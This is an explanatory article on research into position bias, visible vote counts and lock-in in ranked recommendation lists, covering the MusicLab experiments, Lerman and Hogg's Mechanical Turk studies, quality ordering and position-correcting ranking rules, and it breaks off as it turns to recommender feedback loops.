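# Kristina Lerman on position bias, cognitive biases and algorithmic amplification in recommendation

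## How votes, list order and attention interact

Websites with more material than anyone can look through often rely on their users to sort it. The news sites Digg and Reddit, for example, asked people to vote for stories they found interesting and gave the best positions to the stories with the most votes. This method, called peer recommendation, uses people's votes, likes or shares to find good items and decide what other users see.

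Kristina Lerman and Tad Hogg, both physicists by training, have studied how well users' votes pick out the good items from a large volume of content. When they set out the problem in *Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* (2014), users were uploading more than 100 hours of video to YouTube every minute. Similar items often ended up with very different numbers of votes, and the same item could do well on one occasion and badly on another under almost the same conditions.

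Part of the explanation is position bias, people's tendency to look at and choose items near the top of a list more than those below. In *Cognitive Heuristics and Collective Opinions in Peer Recommendation*, Lerman and Hogg (2015) treat it as a mental shortcut that people use because they cannot examine everything. They distinguish it from another shortcut, social influence, which is attention to what other people have chosen. On a website, social influence usually works through a social signal, a displayed summary of other users' choices such as a vote count. Position bias and social influence are easy to confuse because popular items tend to have high vote counts and also appear near the top. But a person has to find an item before its vote count can affect them.

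### Appeal and visibility

Lerman and Hogg avoid the word "quality", which is hard to define and harder to measure. They use appeal instead: the probability that a user who sees an item votes for it. Appeal in this sense belongs to an item and an audience together, so a story about particle physics could have high appeal on one site and low appeal on another. Visibility is the probability that a user looks at an item shown at a given position. Hogg and Lerman (2015), in *Disentangling the Effects of Social Signals*, combine the two in one line:

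probability of a vote = appeal × visibility

Vote records alone cannot determine both appeal and visibility, because doubling every appeal and halving every visibility would leave the predicted votes unchanged. Hogg and Lerman therefore set the visibility of the top position to 1 and measure every other position against it. A story in the middle of their list of 100 had a visibility of about one fifth. Visibility rose slightly at the very end of the list, where a few users concentrated their attention.

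Suppose story A has an appeal of 0.10 and is at the top of the list, while story B has an appeal of 0.15 and is in the middle. A gets 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 votes per user. B, the better story, gets 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03.

| Story | Appeal | Visibility | Expected votes from 1,000 users | Votes ÷ visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, at the top | 0.10 | 1.0 | 100 | 100 |
| B, in mid-list | 0.15 | 0.2 | 30 | 150 |

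A site that ranks by votes will keep A at the top, and A's lead will grow by about 70 votes per thousand users. If B had started at the top, B would have earned 150 votes per thousand users and A only 20, so the site would have kept B at the top instead. To overtake A from mid-list, B would have to be more than five times as appealing as A. In Hogg and Lerman's experiments, the most appealing of 100 stories was only about five times as appealing as the least. Overtaking is easier in a real list than in this example, because neighbouring positions differ little in visibility and a better story can climb past the one just above it.

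Dividing each story's votes by its visibility recovers the true order, as the last column of the table shows. The correction is right on average, but it is noisy for stories that few people have seen. After 100 users, B should have about 3 votes, give or take 1.7, so its estimated appeal is 0.15, give or take 0.085, which is too imprecise to distinguish B from A. After 10,000 users, the margin falls below 0.01.

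Research on web search uses the same product under the name "examination hypothesis", which holds that users click on a result only if they examine it, and that once they have, only its attractiveness affects whether they click. The correction is also well known in that field. *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that weights each click by one over the probability that users examined that position, so a click on a rarely seen result counts for more.

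All of this assumes that position changes only whether people look at an item, not what they think of it, and that assumption can fail. In *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence*, Kang, de Rijke and Oosterhuis (2026) used recordings of where 87 people looked while choosing films from carousels, the rows that viewers swipe sideways on services such as Netflix. Under the hypothesis, a film that someone has looked at should be equally likely to be clicked wherever it appears. Across 2,375 screens, it was not. The films in each row were ordered by popularity, so comparisons along a row mix the effects of position and popularity, but the finding is still a reason to check the product before applying it to new layouts. Lerman and Hogg's experiments used a single vertical list, the layout for which search researchers first proposed the relation.

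Hogg and Lerman also simplify by treating all users as alike in their tastes and habits, and each look at a story as an independent choice, although they noticed that a user who acts on one story often acts on its neighbours. They defend the model as describing the crowd rather than any one person, and report that a model fitted to one experiment correctly predicted users' behaviour in new ones.

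Visibility is also more complicated on a working site, where a story may appear in several lists at once. In *Social Dynamics of Digg*, Hogg and Lerman (2012) combined the chances that a user finds a story in the list of recent stories, in the list of popular ones, or by some other route. If those chances are independent and equal to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the user misses the story with probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36, so its visibility is 0.64.

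### "Rich get richer" and algorithmic amplification

In their 2014 paper, Lerman and Hogg call the loop between votes and position a "rich get richer" effect. They do not use the term "algorithmic amplification", which has since become common and means that a ranking system gives an item more exposure than it would get under a stated baseline, such as random or chronological order. Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026), in *Good Question!*, apply that term to much the same loop. They gave upvotes to randomly chosen questions on the programming site Stack Overflow, and point out that an upvote there both shows the asker that someone approved and raises the question's rank, so that more people see it.

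The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* attributes much of the difficulty of measuring amplification to the lack of a clear neutral baseline. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, argue that no baseline is neutral and ask researchers to name the one they use. They define "relative algorithmic amplification" as the change in what people see when one algorithm replaces another and users behave as before. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, make this kind of comparison between the algorithmic feed on the social network X and its chronological feed.

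Random order is a natural baseline for stories A and B. If each spends half its time in each position, each has an average visibility of 0.6. Ranking by votes raises A's visibility to 1, an amplification of about 1.7 times, and cuts B's to a third of the baseline. This calculation is easy because the example fixes how users behave. On a real site, the ranking depends on votes and votes depend on the ranking, so their effects are hard to separate using records of ordinary use.

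### The MusicLab experiments

The best-known controlled study of this feedback came eight years before Lerman and Hogg's paper. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts wanted to know why hit songs are so much more successful than other songs, yet so hard to predict. They built a website, MusicLab, and recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a site popular with American teenagers. Participants could choose among 48 songs by little-known bands. They clicked on a song to hear it, rated it from one to five stars, and could then download it.

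The site randomly assigned one in five newcomers to an independent condition, which showed only the names of bands and songs. The others went to one of eight social-influence worlds, which also showed how many earlier participants in the same world had downloaded each song. These parallel worlds all began with the same songs and no downloads, so each was a repeat of the same experiment with different people. A real music market has only one history, so nobody can say whether its hits would have been hits a second time. If success simply followed listeners' tastes, which the independent condition measured, the eight worlds should have ended up nearly alike.

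Salganik and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is based on the average difference in download share between pairs of songs. It is scaled so that 0 means equal shares and values near 1 mean that one song takes almost all the downloads. In the example above, equal visibility would split the votes between A and B 40 to 60, a Gini coefficient of 0.10. With A at the top, the split is 77 to 23 and the coefficient rises to 0.27, although nobody's opinion of either story has changed. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the difference in a song's share between two worlds, averaged over all 28 pairs of worlds and all 48 songs.

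They ran two successive experiments. In the grid experiment, the site displayed the songs in three columns and shuffled their positions for each participant. The social-influence worlds differed from the independent condition only in showing download counts. In the sorted-list experiment, the songs appeared in a single column. Participants in the social-influence worlds saw download counts and the songs ranked from most to least downloaded, while participants in the independent condition saw a random order and no counts.

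Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012) reanalyzed the data in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* and described the original results as follows.

| | Gini, independent | Gini, social influence | Unpredictability, independent | Unpredictability, social influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid experiment | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Sorted-list experiment | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.004 | 0.0127 |

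Inequality and unpredictability rose in both experiments when participants could see the counts, and rose much more with the sorted list. The unpredictability figures are small because an average song's share is only 1/48, or about 0.021. In the sorted-list experiment, a song's share differed between two worlds by about 60 per cent of that. Taste still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but Salganik and colleagues found that almost any other outcome was possible.

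The effect of early luck also faded somewhat. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half. In 15 of the 16 worlds, the later downloads matched the independent ranking more closely. The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the grid experiment, but only from 0.58 to 0.66 in the sorted-list experiment, where popular songs also held the top places.

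The grid experiment is good evidence that visible counts have an effect of their own, because no song could keep a favourable position from one participant to the next. The sorted-list result is harder to interpret, because songs at the top of a column draw attention whether or not counts are shown. Krumme and colleagues found this in the independent condition, where participants clicked more on songs near the top of a randomly ordered list. They called position the missing link in earlier analyses. Salganik and colleagues had attributed the sorted-list result to a stronger social signal. Subtracting the grid result from the sorted-list result would not isolate the effect of position, because the layout and the participants also differed. Participants were 36 per cent female in the grid experiment and 74 per cent female in the sorted-list experiment.

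Krumme and colleagues went further and argued that other people's downloads affected only which songs participants tried, not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. Their evidence is that the songs people tried most often were no more likely than others to be downloaded once heard. But these participants saw no download counts, so this is only indirect evidence about the effect of seeing them.

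Sorting a list by popularity may signal what others chose as well as direct attention. Hashemi and colleagues repeated the MusicLab design with 13 language models, which read lyrics instead of hearing songs. Most showed very little position bias when they saw no counts. Yet in 12 of the 13, sorting the titles by popularity pushed the recommendations further from the models' independent choices than showing counts with the titles in random order did. The instructions described how the list was ordered, so the order itself could act as a social signal. Human participants could also have inferred that the list was sorted by popularity if they saw download counts fall down the page.

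MusicLab never sorted the songs by popularity while hiding the counts, an arrangement Lerman and Hogg later tested with science stories. It therefore didn't establish how much of the inequality and unpredictability came from seeing other people's choices and how much came from the songs' positions in the list.

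## Controlled experiments on list order and visible vote counts

In their 2014 experiment, Lerman and Hogg hid the vote counts and didn't tell participants how they had ordered the list, so participants had no reason to think the order reflected other people's opinions. Any inequality or unpredictability beyond what the items' appeal and chance would produce would have to come from position.

### Five orderings of the same stories

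The list held 100 science stories from the New York Times and university press releases, each with a title, a short description and a link to the full text. The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They earned $0.12 for recommending the stories they thought reported important scientific topics, and each recommendation counted as a vote. They had to scroll to see the whole list, which was on one page. Anyone who tried to finish with fewer than five votes or clicks on links got a message asking for five recommendations.

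Some people click through low-paid tasks as fast as they can. Of the 4,007 workers who accepted the task, 2,643 completed it, which included solving an arithmetic problem. Lerman and Hogg then dropped those who had voted for more than 20 stories and kept 1,518 users, who voted for about nine stories each. They admit the cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but the users they kept typically took 25 seconds per vote, while those they dropped took less than 10.

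Each user saw the stories in one of five orderings. Random order, shuffled separately for each user, was the control. Fixed order was the same for everyone, and reverse order was the fixed order from bottom to top. Popularity ordering put the story with the most votes so far first, and recency ordering put the story with the latest vote first. Twitter worked much like recency ordering at the time, because each retweet put a post back at the top of followers' streams. Popularity and recency ordering both depend on earlier users' votes, so Lerman and Hogg ran each in two parallel worlds.

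Random order also let Lerman and Hogg measure each story's appeal. Because each story appeared in many different positions, the share of users who voted for it reflects how much people liked it. This share varied about fourfold among the stories. They then compared the votes cast at each position with the number expected from the appeal of the stories shown there. A story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower down, so position could matter as much as content.

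The table gives Lerman and Hogg's main results. A correlation of 1 would mean that votes rose exactly in line with appeal, and 0 would mean that the two had no linear relation.

| Ordering | Users | Correlation of votes with appeal | Correlation between worlds, most appealing quarter | Share of first 20 places held by the 20 most appealing stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 199 | used to measure appeal | – | about 20% |
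| Recency | 479 in two worlds | 0.69 and 0.70 | 0.81 | under 40% for most users |
| Popularity | 402 in two worlds | 0.53 and 0.56 | 0.34 | at least 40% for most users |
| Fixed | 217 | 0.36 | – | – |
| Reverse | 221 | 0.35 | – | – |

The measure of appeal is imprecise. The average story got votes from 9.4 per cent of the 199 users in the random condition, and a sample of that size leaves a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. A story needed 11.6 per cent to be in the most appealing quarter, so chance could have put an average story there. This noise probably lowers all the correlations with appeal in the table, but it gives no reason to doubt that recency ordering did better than popularity ordering.

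### Why popularity ordering froze

Popularity ordering nearly stopped changing after about 50 users. At the start, a single vote lifts a story above dozens of others that have none. But stories near the top collect votes faster, so the gaps widen. If a story at the top gets 0.30 votes per user and an equally appealing story in the middle gets 0.06, then after 50 users the first has 15 votes and the second has 3. One more vote won't move the second story far, and after 100 users the gap has doubled to 24. By then the list works much like a fixed order chosen by the first few dozen users. A better story that arrives later has little chance of reaching the top.

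Recency ordering avoids this because a story's position depends only on when it last received a vote, so an early lead in total votes gives no lasting advantage. Each user votes for about nine stories, so a story at the top soon moves down unless someone votes for it again, which is more likely if the story is appealing. Lerman and Hogg found that votes under recency ordering were only slightly more unequal than differences in appeal alone would produce, while votes under popularity ordering were much more unequal.

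The two popularity worlds had the same Gini coefficient but different winners. Among the 25 most appealing stories, a quarter of the total, votes in the two worlds correlated at only 0.34, which is compatible with no relation in a sample that small. Both worlds started from the same order, which should have made them more alike, so the difference probably came from what the first users happened to choose. The less appealing stories got few votes in both worlds under either ordering. Each of these comparisons uses only one pair of worlds, whereas MusicLab's grid and sorted-list experiments had 28 pairs each.

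A later analysis by Hogg and Lerman also suggests that position influences votes. They predicted each story's votes from its positions alone and, separately, from its appeal alone. Under popularity ordering, the predictions from position were off by about 24 per cent on average and those from appeal by about 46 per cent. Under recency ordering, both were off by 27 to 30 per cent. The comparison doesn't separate the two causes completely, because a story's position under popularity ordering partly reflects its appeal.

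### Measuring appeal or showing the best stories

Lerman and Hogg proposed recency ordering for sites that want to learn what their users like, although later modelling work has raised doubts about it. Random order would measure appeal better, but most of what users upload is of little interest to others, and people who see mainly dull stories may not come back.

Recency ordering has a similar drawback. With popularity ordering, the first 20 places usually included at least 8 of the top 20 stories, but most users of the recency list saw fewer than 8 there, and some saw very few. This is probably because the first 20 places in a recency list hold little more than the choices of the last two or three users, while a popularity list adds up the choices of everyone so far. The vote totals in a popularity list exaggerate the differences between stories, but the stories at the top are still better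 than average. Popularity ordering can therefore be worse than recency ordering for measuring appeal but better for showing readers good stories.

Lerman and Hogg suggested that a site could get both benefits by estimating each story's appeal from the responses of a first group of users, then giving the best positions to the stories with the highest estimates. They did not test this in the experiment. The method's success would depend on the size of the first group, since even 199 users left a margin of 2 percentage points, and halving that would take about 800. The first group would also see a worse list.

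The suggestion assumes that a story's appeal doesn't change after the first group has voted. That was reasonable for these science stories, which Hogg and Lerman chose partly because they go out of date slowly, but it would be less reasonable for sports results or breaking news. Lerman and Hogg thought recency ordering suited such material because it can bring newer items to the top quickly.

### Adding visible vote counts

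Hogg and Lerman next repeated the task with another 813 users, who could see how many earlier users had voted for each story. All counts started from zero. About half the users saw the stories in fixed order and half in recency order, with two parallel worlds for each order. For comparison, they reused the votes of the 2014 users, who had seen no counts. They report no measurable change in how users responded to the stories over the several months of the experiments.

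Hogg and Lerman used appeal and visibility to predict how many votes each story would have received without visible counts. Relative to that prediction, stories with the highest counts got about twice as many votes as stories with the lowest. The same comparison gives ratios of about 3 for appeal and 4 for position, so they describe the effect of counts as about half as strong as that of content or position.

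The factor of two is based on few observations. Hogg and Lerman divided the range of counts into four parts, and users saw a story with a count in the top part in only 165 of 81,300 cases. However, the first 100 users in each world, who saw only lower counts, responded about as strongly to the differences between them. People may therefore compare the counts in a list and pay less attention to their absolute size.

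Users also voted for more of the stories whose full text they opened when counts were shown, 66 per cent compared with 50 per cent without counts. The counts might simply have led people to open better stories, so Hogg and Lerman compared the figures story by story. Most stories still got votes from a larger share of the people who opened them when counts were shown, and the effect was larger for stories with more votes. The comparison can't rule out a difference in who opened the stories, since only about a quarter of users opened any.

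This result conflicts with Krumme and colleagues' argument that other people's downloads affected only which songs participants tried. But MusicLab's participants chose songs for themselves, while Hogg and Lerman's users recommended stories to others, and earlier users' opinions are arguably more relevant to a recommendation.

Users who saw vote counts spent about 40 seconds, or 20 per cent, less on the task. Among users who opened any stories, those who saw counts opened 2.5 on average, compared with 4.3 for those who did not. In both orderings, votes were more unequal when counts were visible. Yet Hogg and Lerman found no measurable change in how well votes matched the stories' appeal, and concluded that counts made peer recommendation more efficient.

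For this test they estimated appeal with their model, which corrects for position, so the correlations are not comparable with those from 2014. In recency order, the correlation was 0.77 without visible vote counts and 0.79 with them. In fixed order, it was 0.45 without counts and 0.34 with them. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 100 stories each correlation is uncertain by nearly 0.1, so the experiment could have missed a moderate loss of accuracy in fixed order.

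Hogg and Lerman did not combine visible counts with popularity ordering, the arrangement used in MusicLab's sorted-list experiment. In that arrangement, the votes a story gains from its high count also move it up the list, where it gains still more votes, so their finding that counts do little harm may not hold.

### Can position explain MusicLab?

Lerman and Hogg concluded from the 2014 experiment that unequal and unpredictable outcomes could arise without social influence. The popularity worlds support this, since users there saw no counts and didn't know how the list was ordered. Hogg and Lerman later wrote that ordering alone could explain much of the inequality and unpredictability that others had attributed to social influence.

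MusicLab's grid experiment limits that argument, because it showed download counts but placed the songs at random. Salganik and Watts (2009), in *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, report that downloads were more unequal in all eight of the experiment's worlds than in the independent condition. When counts were visible, participants had about a 20 per cent chance of listening to the song most popular at the time and about a 7 per cent chance of listening to one of average popularity. Without counts, a song's current popularity made no difference to its chance of being heard. Position can't explain this, since popular songs were no more likely than others to be well placed.

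When the site also sorted the songs by popularity, even the least unequal world was more unequal than any in the grid experiment. The chance of listening to the most popular song rose to almost 50 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for a song in the middle of the list.

Visible vote counts alone were therefore enough to make outcomes more unequal and less predictable, and so was list position alone. MusicLab's sorted list combined the two, and the 2014 experiment can't show how much each contributed there, because the effects may differ in size between the two studies. Lerman and Hogg's users voted for about nine stories each, whereas Salganik and colleagues report that more than half of MusicLab's participants downloaded nothing.

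How far people explore a list also matters. In a third MusicLab experiment, Salganik and Watts showed the sorted list with counts to a new, generally older group. They listened to 7.2 songs on average, compared with 3.5 in the earlier sorted-list experiment. Inequality was similar, but the outcomes seemed more predictable. Salganik and Watts suspect that the extra listening kept good songs from going unnoticed, although the two groups also had different musical tastes.

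In the science-story experiments, a message asked users to make five recommendations. It may have led some users to go further down the list than they otherwise would have, and others to vote for whatever was at the top. Either effect could have changed the strength of position bias, and Lerman and Hogg had no comparison group without the message.

### A Reddit feed in 2025

More recently, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, showed 585 Reddit users in the United States screenshots of r/popular, the mixed-topic feed that Reddit shows to visitors who haven't logged in. Each screenshot contained ten posts, and participants had two minutes to pick one to three that they wanted to read more about. They did this for three sets of posts.

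The researchers rotated each set, so the same post appeared at different ranks for different people while its neighbours stayed mostly the same. Some participants saw upvote and comment counts, and the others saw neither.

Posts at ranks 6 to 10 had about 40 per cent lower odds of selection (the chance of being picked divided by the chance of not being picked) than the same posts at the top. Participants picked the top post 628 times and the tenth post 426 times, about a third less often. The effect was much weaker than the fivefold difference in Lerman and Hogg's list, as one would expect when people choose from ten posts rather than a hundred. Only 27 of the 585 participants named position as a reason for their choices.

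Chan and colleagues found no significant effect of showing the upvote and comment numbers, or of how high they were. Their test was weaker than Hogg and Lerman's, so this does not clearly contradict the earlier result. They estimated that showing the numbers raised the odds of selection by 14 per cent, with a plausible range from a 23 per cent decrease to a 63 per cent increase. Most of the posts also had tens of thousands of upvotes, so the numbers did little to distinguish them, whereas in Hogg and Lerman's lists some stories had many votes and others had none.

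Participants also rated six posts from each set for relevance, quality and whether they seemed misleading. A post's rank had no significant effect on any of these ratings, which fits Lerman and Hogg's assumption that position affects only whether people look at a post. However, participants rated each post in a pop-up window that showed only that post, which may have weakened any effect of rank. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a difference might appear in longer feeds.

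The experiment confirms that position affects attention on a modern feed. It doesn't test the feedback loop in which votes change the ranking, because participants' choices had no effect on what later participants saw. Researchers at Cornell Tech, Cornell University and Graze Social have listed a trial on this feedback in online news feeds in the AEA RCT Registry, which lists planned trials in the social sciences. They plan to finish it in March 2027.

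## Mathematical models of lock-in and the ranking rules built on them

Lock-in means that an item that gets ahead early stays ahead, whether or not it is the best, as happened when popularity ordering froze in the 2014 experiment. Lerman, Hogg and others have used mathematical models to work out when lock-in happens and to design ranking rules that avoid it.

### Quality ordering

Van Hentenryck, Abeliuk and colleagues (2018), in *On the Optimality and Predictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, model a market like MusicLab, where people try an item before deciding whether to take it. They separate two things that Hogg and Lerman's appeal combines: how strongly an item's title attracts people, and the probability that someone who tries the item goes on to buy it. They call the second one quality. Visitors can also see how many people have bought each item, so the chance that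 the next visitor tries an item is proportional to

visibility × (attraction of the title + purchases so far)

Multiplying this by the item's quality gives its relative chance of making the next sale.

Each purchase makes the next one more likely, so an item's purchases grow like compound interest, at a rate of visibility × quality. Suppose the top position has a visibility of 1 and the second 0.5, and items X and Y have qualities of 0.4 and 0.6. If X is ahead, popularity ordering puts it first, so X grows at a rate of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 and Y at 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the worse item pulls further ahead. If the site puts Y first, Y's rate is 0.6 and X's is 0.2, so Y eventually overtakes X however far behind it starts.

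Quality ordering always puts the best item first, which gives it the highest rate. Van Hentenryck and colleagues prove that the best item's share of purchases then approaches 100 per cent, and that visible purchase counts increase the expected number of purchases. In their simulations of 50 songs, the best song got the most downloads in all 400 runs, even when the best songs had the least attractive titles. With popularity ordering, results varied widely from run to run. They conclude that the outcome depends on how the site orders the items, and that social influence alone doesn't make a market unpredictable.

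The proof assumes that the site knows each item's quality, that visitors all have the same tastes, and that an item's appeal rises in proportion to its purchases. Related papers relax some of these assumptions. *Popularity Signals in Trial-Offer Markets with Social Influence and Position Bias* (2015) finds that early luck can again decide the winner if visitors respond more than proportionally to purchase counts. *Market Segmentation in Online Platforms* (2015) finds that when groups of visitors have different tastes, showing purchase counts can do harm if the site ranks items by their average quality. Van Hentenryck and colleagues also judge a market only by its number of purchases. By that standard, the ideal outcome is for one item to take every sale, which is the most unequal outcome possible.

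### The 2017 test of quality ordering

Three of these researchers joined Lerman and Hogg to test quality ordering on real readers. In *Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*, Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues (2017) recruited 1,621 unpaid participants through Google ads. Each participant saw ten science stories in a column, chose one to read, and could then recommend it. Some participants also saw a bar beside each story showing its number of recommendations relative to the leading story's.

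The researchers tested four policies: popularity ordering with bars, quality ordering with bars, quality ordering without bars, and random order without bars. Each policy had four parallel worlds of about 100 participants. Quality ordering ranked stories by the share of their readers who recommended them, and the researchers updated this ranking during the experiment.

| Policy | Average share of recommendations for the leading story | Gini coefficient |
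|---|---|---|
| Popularity ordering, with bars | 50% | 0.57 |
| Quality ordering, with bars | 35% | 0.52 |
| Quality ordering, without bars | 27% | 0.45 |
| Random order, without bars | 19% | 0.35 |

Under popularity ordering, a different story won in each world, and Abeliuk and colleagues describe two of the four winners as low-quality. Under quality ordering with bars, two stories of similarly high quality won two worlds each. Outcomes were significantly more predictable than under popularity ordering (p < 0.01), but this p-value is probably too small because it comes from comparing six overlapping pairs drawn from only four worlds per policy.

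Quality ordering with bars was not significantly more unpredictable than quality ordering without them (p = 0.20) or random order (p = 0.066). But the experiment was too small to show that the policies were equally predictable. Abeliuk and colleagues calculate that they would have needed 50 worlds per policy to confirm a difference of the observed size in the first comparison, and 16 in the second.

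The design also favoured quality ordering. Abeliuk and colleagues estimated each story's quality from the readers in all 16 worlds, so every quality-ordered world showed the same list at any given time. Each popularity-ordered world had its own list, which could diverge from the others. Some of the gain in predictability therefore came from sharing a list.

Pooling also made the quality estimates much more precise. With 100 participants and ten stories, a single world had about ten readers per story, so the estimated share who recommend a story had a margin of about 0.16 either way. The true shares ranged only from about 0.35 to 0.5, so it would have been hard to tell the best story from the worst using data from one world. A real site has only one world, though it may have far more readers. Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest estimation methods that correct for bias.

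They also conclude that quality ordering made the market more efficient. Their theory defines efficiency as the expected number of purchases, but in the experiment they inferred it from which stories became most popular, without comparing how many recommendations each policy produced. Any gain would have been small, because only about half the readers of the best story recommended it, compared with about a third for the worst.

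### When a better answer cannot overtake

Ordering by quality requires a measure of quality. Abeliuk and colleagues could calculate one because they recorded who had read each story, but many sites record only votes. Burghardt, Hogg and colleagues, including Lerman, developed a model for such sites in *Origins of Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking* (2020), using the simplest possible list, two answers to one question.

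Researchers gave about 1,800 workers on Mechanical Turk ten questions each, such as how many dots a picture contained or how much larger one shape was than another. A third of the workers typed in their own guesses. The others chose the better of two randomly generated answers, shown one above the other. They chose the first answer 52 per cent of the time when they knew nothing about the order, and 59 per cent when it was labelled the most popular, a label the researchers assigned at random.

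The model has three parts. A fraction r of people choose at random. Of the rest, a fraction p choose the first answer whatever it says, which is the position bias. Everyone else chooses the answer closer to their own guess, and s is the probability that this is the first answer. So:

probability of choosing the first answer = r/2 + (1 − r) × [p + (1 − p) × s]

Burghardt and colleagues estimated p at 0.05 and r at 0.28 without the label, and p at 0.21 and r at 0.08 with it. If the better answer is equally likely to be in either place, the formula gives 52 per cent for the first answer without the label and 60 per cent with it, close to what they observed.

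Now let s stand for the unbiased preference for the better answer, wherever it appears. If that answer is in second place, it gets no help from position bias, and its share of the votes is

r/2 + (1 − r) × (1 − p) × s

To be sure of overtaking eventually, it needs more than half the votes while it is still in second place. Setting this expression above 1/2 and simplifying gives

s > 1 / (2 × (1 − p))

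The random choices cancel out because they help both answers equally. With p = 0.2, the threshold is 0.625. Below it, people still prefer the better answer when position doesn't affect their choice, but whichever answer is first gets most of the votes. The table uses p = 0.2 and r = 0.09, the values in the paper's simulations.

| Unbiased preference for the better answer (s) | Its share of votes in second place | Its share of votes in first place | Share of time recency ordering puts it first |
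|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 45% | 63% | 54% |
| 0.60 | 48% | 66% | 59% |
| 0.70 | 55% | 74% | 68% |
| 0.80 | 63% | 81% | 77% |

At s = 0.6, a worse answer in first place gets 52 of every 100 votes, so its lead tends to grow and the outcome depends on the early votes. If both answers start with no votes and the site breaks ties at random, the formula implies that the better one ends up ahead for good about 90 per cent of the time. If the worse one starts ten votes ahead, this falls to about 44 per cent, and if it starts 200 ahead, the better answer has almost no chance. Such head starts are common on question-and-answer sites, where one answer may appear hours before another. In Burghardt and colleagues' simulations, the effect persisted even after 20,000 votes.

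The threshold may also explain why only MusicLab's best and worst songs had fairly predictable results, since only large differences in quality overcome position bias. Gaeta, Garetto and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion with an independent model in *Reconciling the Quality vs Popularity Dichotomy in Online Cultural Markets*. They assumed instead that users can pick out the best item only from a random part of the list, and found that ranking by popularity does serious harm under some conditions and none under others.

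### Correcting votes for position

Burghardt and colleagues propose a ranking rule called RAICR ("Rectifying Algorithmic Instabilities in Crowdsourced Ranking"). The site records how many votes each answer got in first place and in second place. Given values for p and r, the rule finds the value of s that makes those votes most likely, then shows the answer that people would prefer without position bias.

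Suppose 1,000 people vote while the worse answer is first, and the better one gets 482 votes. Popularity ordering would leave it in second place. RAICR subtracts the 4.5 per cent of votes that random choice would give it and divides the rest by (1 − r) × (1 − p) = 0.728, which gives s = (0.482 − 0.045) / 0.728 = 0.60. The site should therefore move this answer to first place. Any answer that gets more than 41 per cent of the votes while in second place is probably the better one. With 1,000 votes, the estimate of s has a margin of error of about 0.02. With 50 votes the margin is about 0.1, so mistakes are still common.

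In the simulations, RAICR did at least as well as popularity ordering after 20 to 50 votes, and almost always put the better answer first after 20,000. The simulated voters behaved exactly as the model assumes, which favours a rule derived from that model. Burghardt and colleagues also tested RAICR with wrong parameter values. Ignoring random choice made little difference. When they also assumed a position bias of 0.2 instead of the true 0.1, RAICR did slightly worse than popularity ordering after 20,000 votes if both answers started level, but still did better if the worse answer had a head start.

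Errors of this size are likely in practice. With the "most popular" label, the estimated position bias was about 0.15 for questions about ratios and 0.36 for counting dots, which puts the thresholds at 0.59 and 0.78 respectively. A site with many kinds of question might need a separate estimate for each, and it would have to vary the order to get them. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) shows that, for a common family of search models, a site can separate the effects of position and relevance if some of the same results appear in different positions and these overlaps connect all the positions.

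Tests of similar corrections on real search engines have had mixed results. Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, report that weighting clicks according to the chance that users saw each result substantially improved a working search engine. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, tried several such corrections on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu and found clear position bias. The corrections made click predictions more accurate but did not reliably bring the rankings closer to experts' judgements of relevance. Experts and users may want different things from a search, so the corrections could still have recovered what users preferred.

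Correcting for position bias can also spread attention more widely without making the ranking measurably more relevant. In *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias*, Dzhoha and Celikik (2024) tested such a correction on the online fashion shop Zalando. Views and purchases became more evenly spread across the products, with no loss of engagement or revenue.

### The limits of recency ordering

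The two-answer model also qualifies Lerman and Hogg's 2014 case for recency ordering. Under this ordering, the answer with the latest vote is first, so the share of time an answer spends in first place equals its share of the votes. At s = 0.6, the better answer gets 66 per cent of the votes when it is first and 48 per cent when it is second. If x is the share of time it spends in first place, then x = 0.66x + 0.48(1 − x), so x = 0.59. About four in ten visitors see the worse answer first, however many votes the site collects.

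In all the simulations, RAICR put the better answer first more often than recency ordering did. Popularity ordering also beat recency ordering when the answers differed clearly in quality, but it did worse than recency ordering when they were close in quality and the worse answer had a head start.

This is consistent with the 2014 finding that votes under recency ordering matched the stories' appeal fairly well. In the two-answer model, the better answer gets 59 per cent of the votes under recency ordering, almost the same as the 60 per cent of people who would prefer it without position bias. If nobody chose at random, the two figures would be equal at any level of position bias. As in the 2014 experiment, recency ordering is better for measuring preferences than for showing people the best items. A site could collect votes under recency ordering and then permanently put the answer with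 the most votes first, without estimating p or r. However, this result is for two answers and one vote per person, and may not hold for a list of 100 stories where each user votes for about nine.

### Recommenders that learn from their own results

All these rules give every visitor the same list. Many sites instead predict what each person will like, then retrain the model on that person's responses to its recommendations. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops* (2022), Burghardt and Lerman simulated such a system with 4,000 agents and 200 items. They gave each agent fixed preferences, which the recommender had to learn from the agents' choices.

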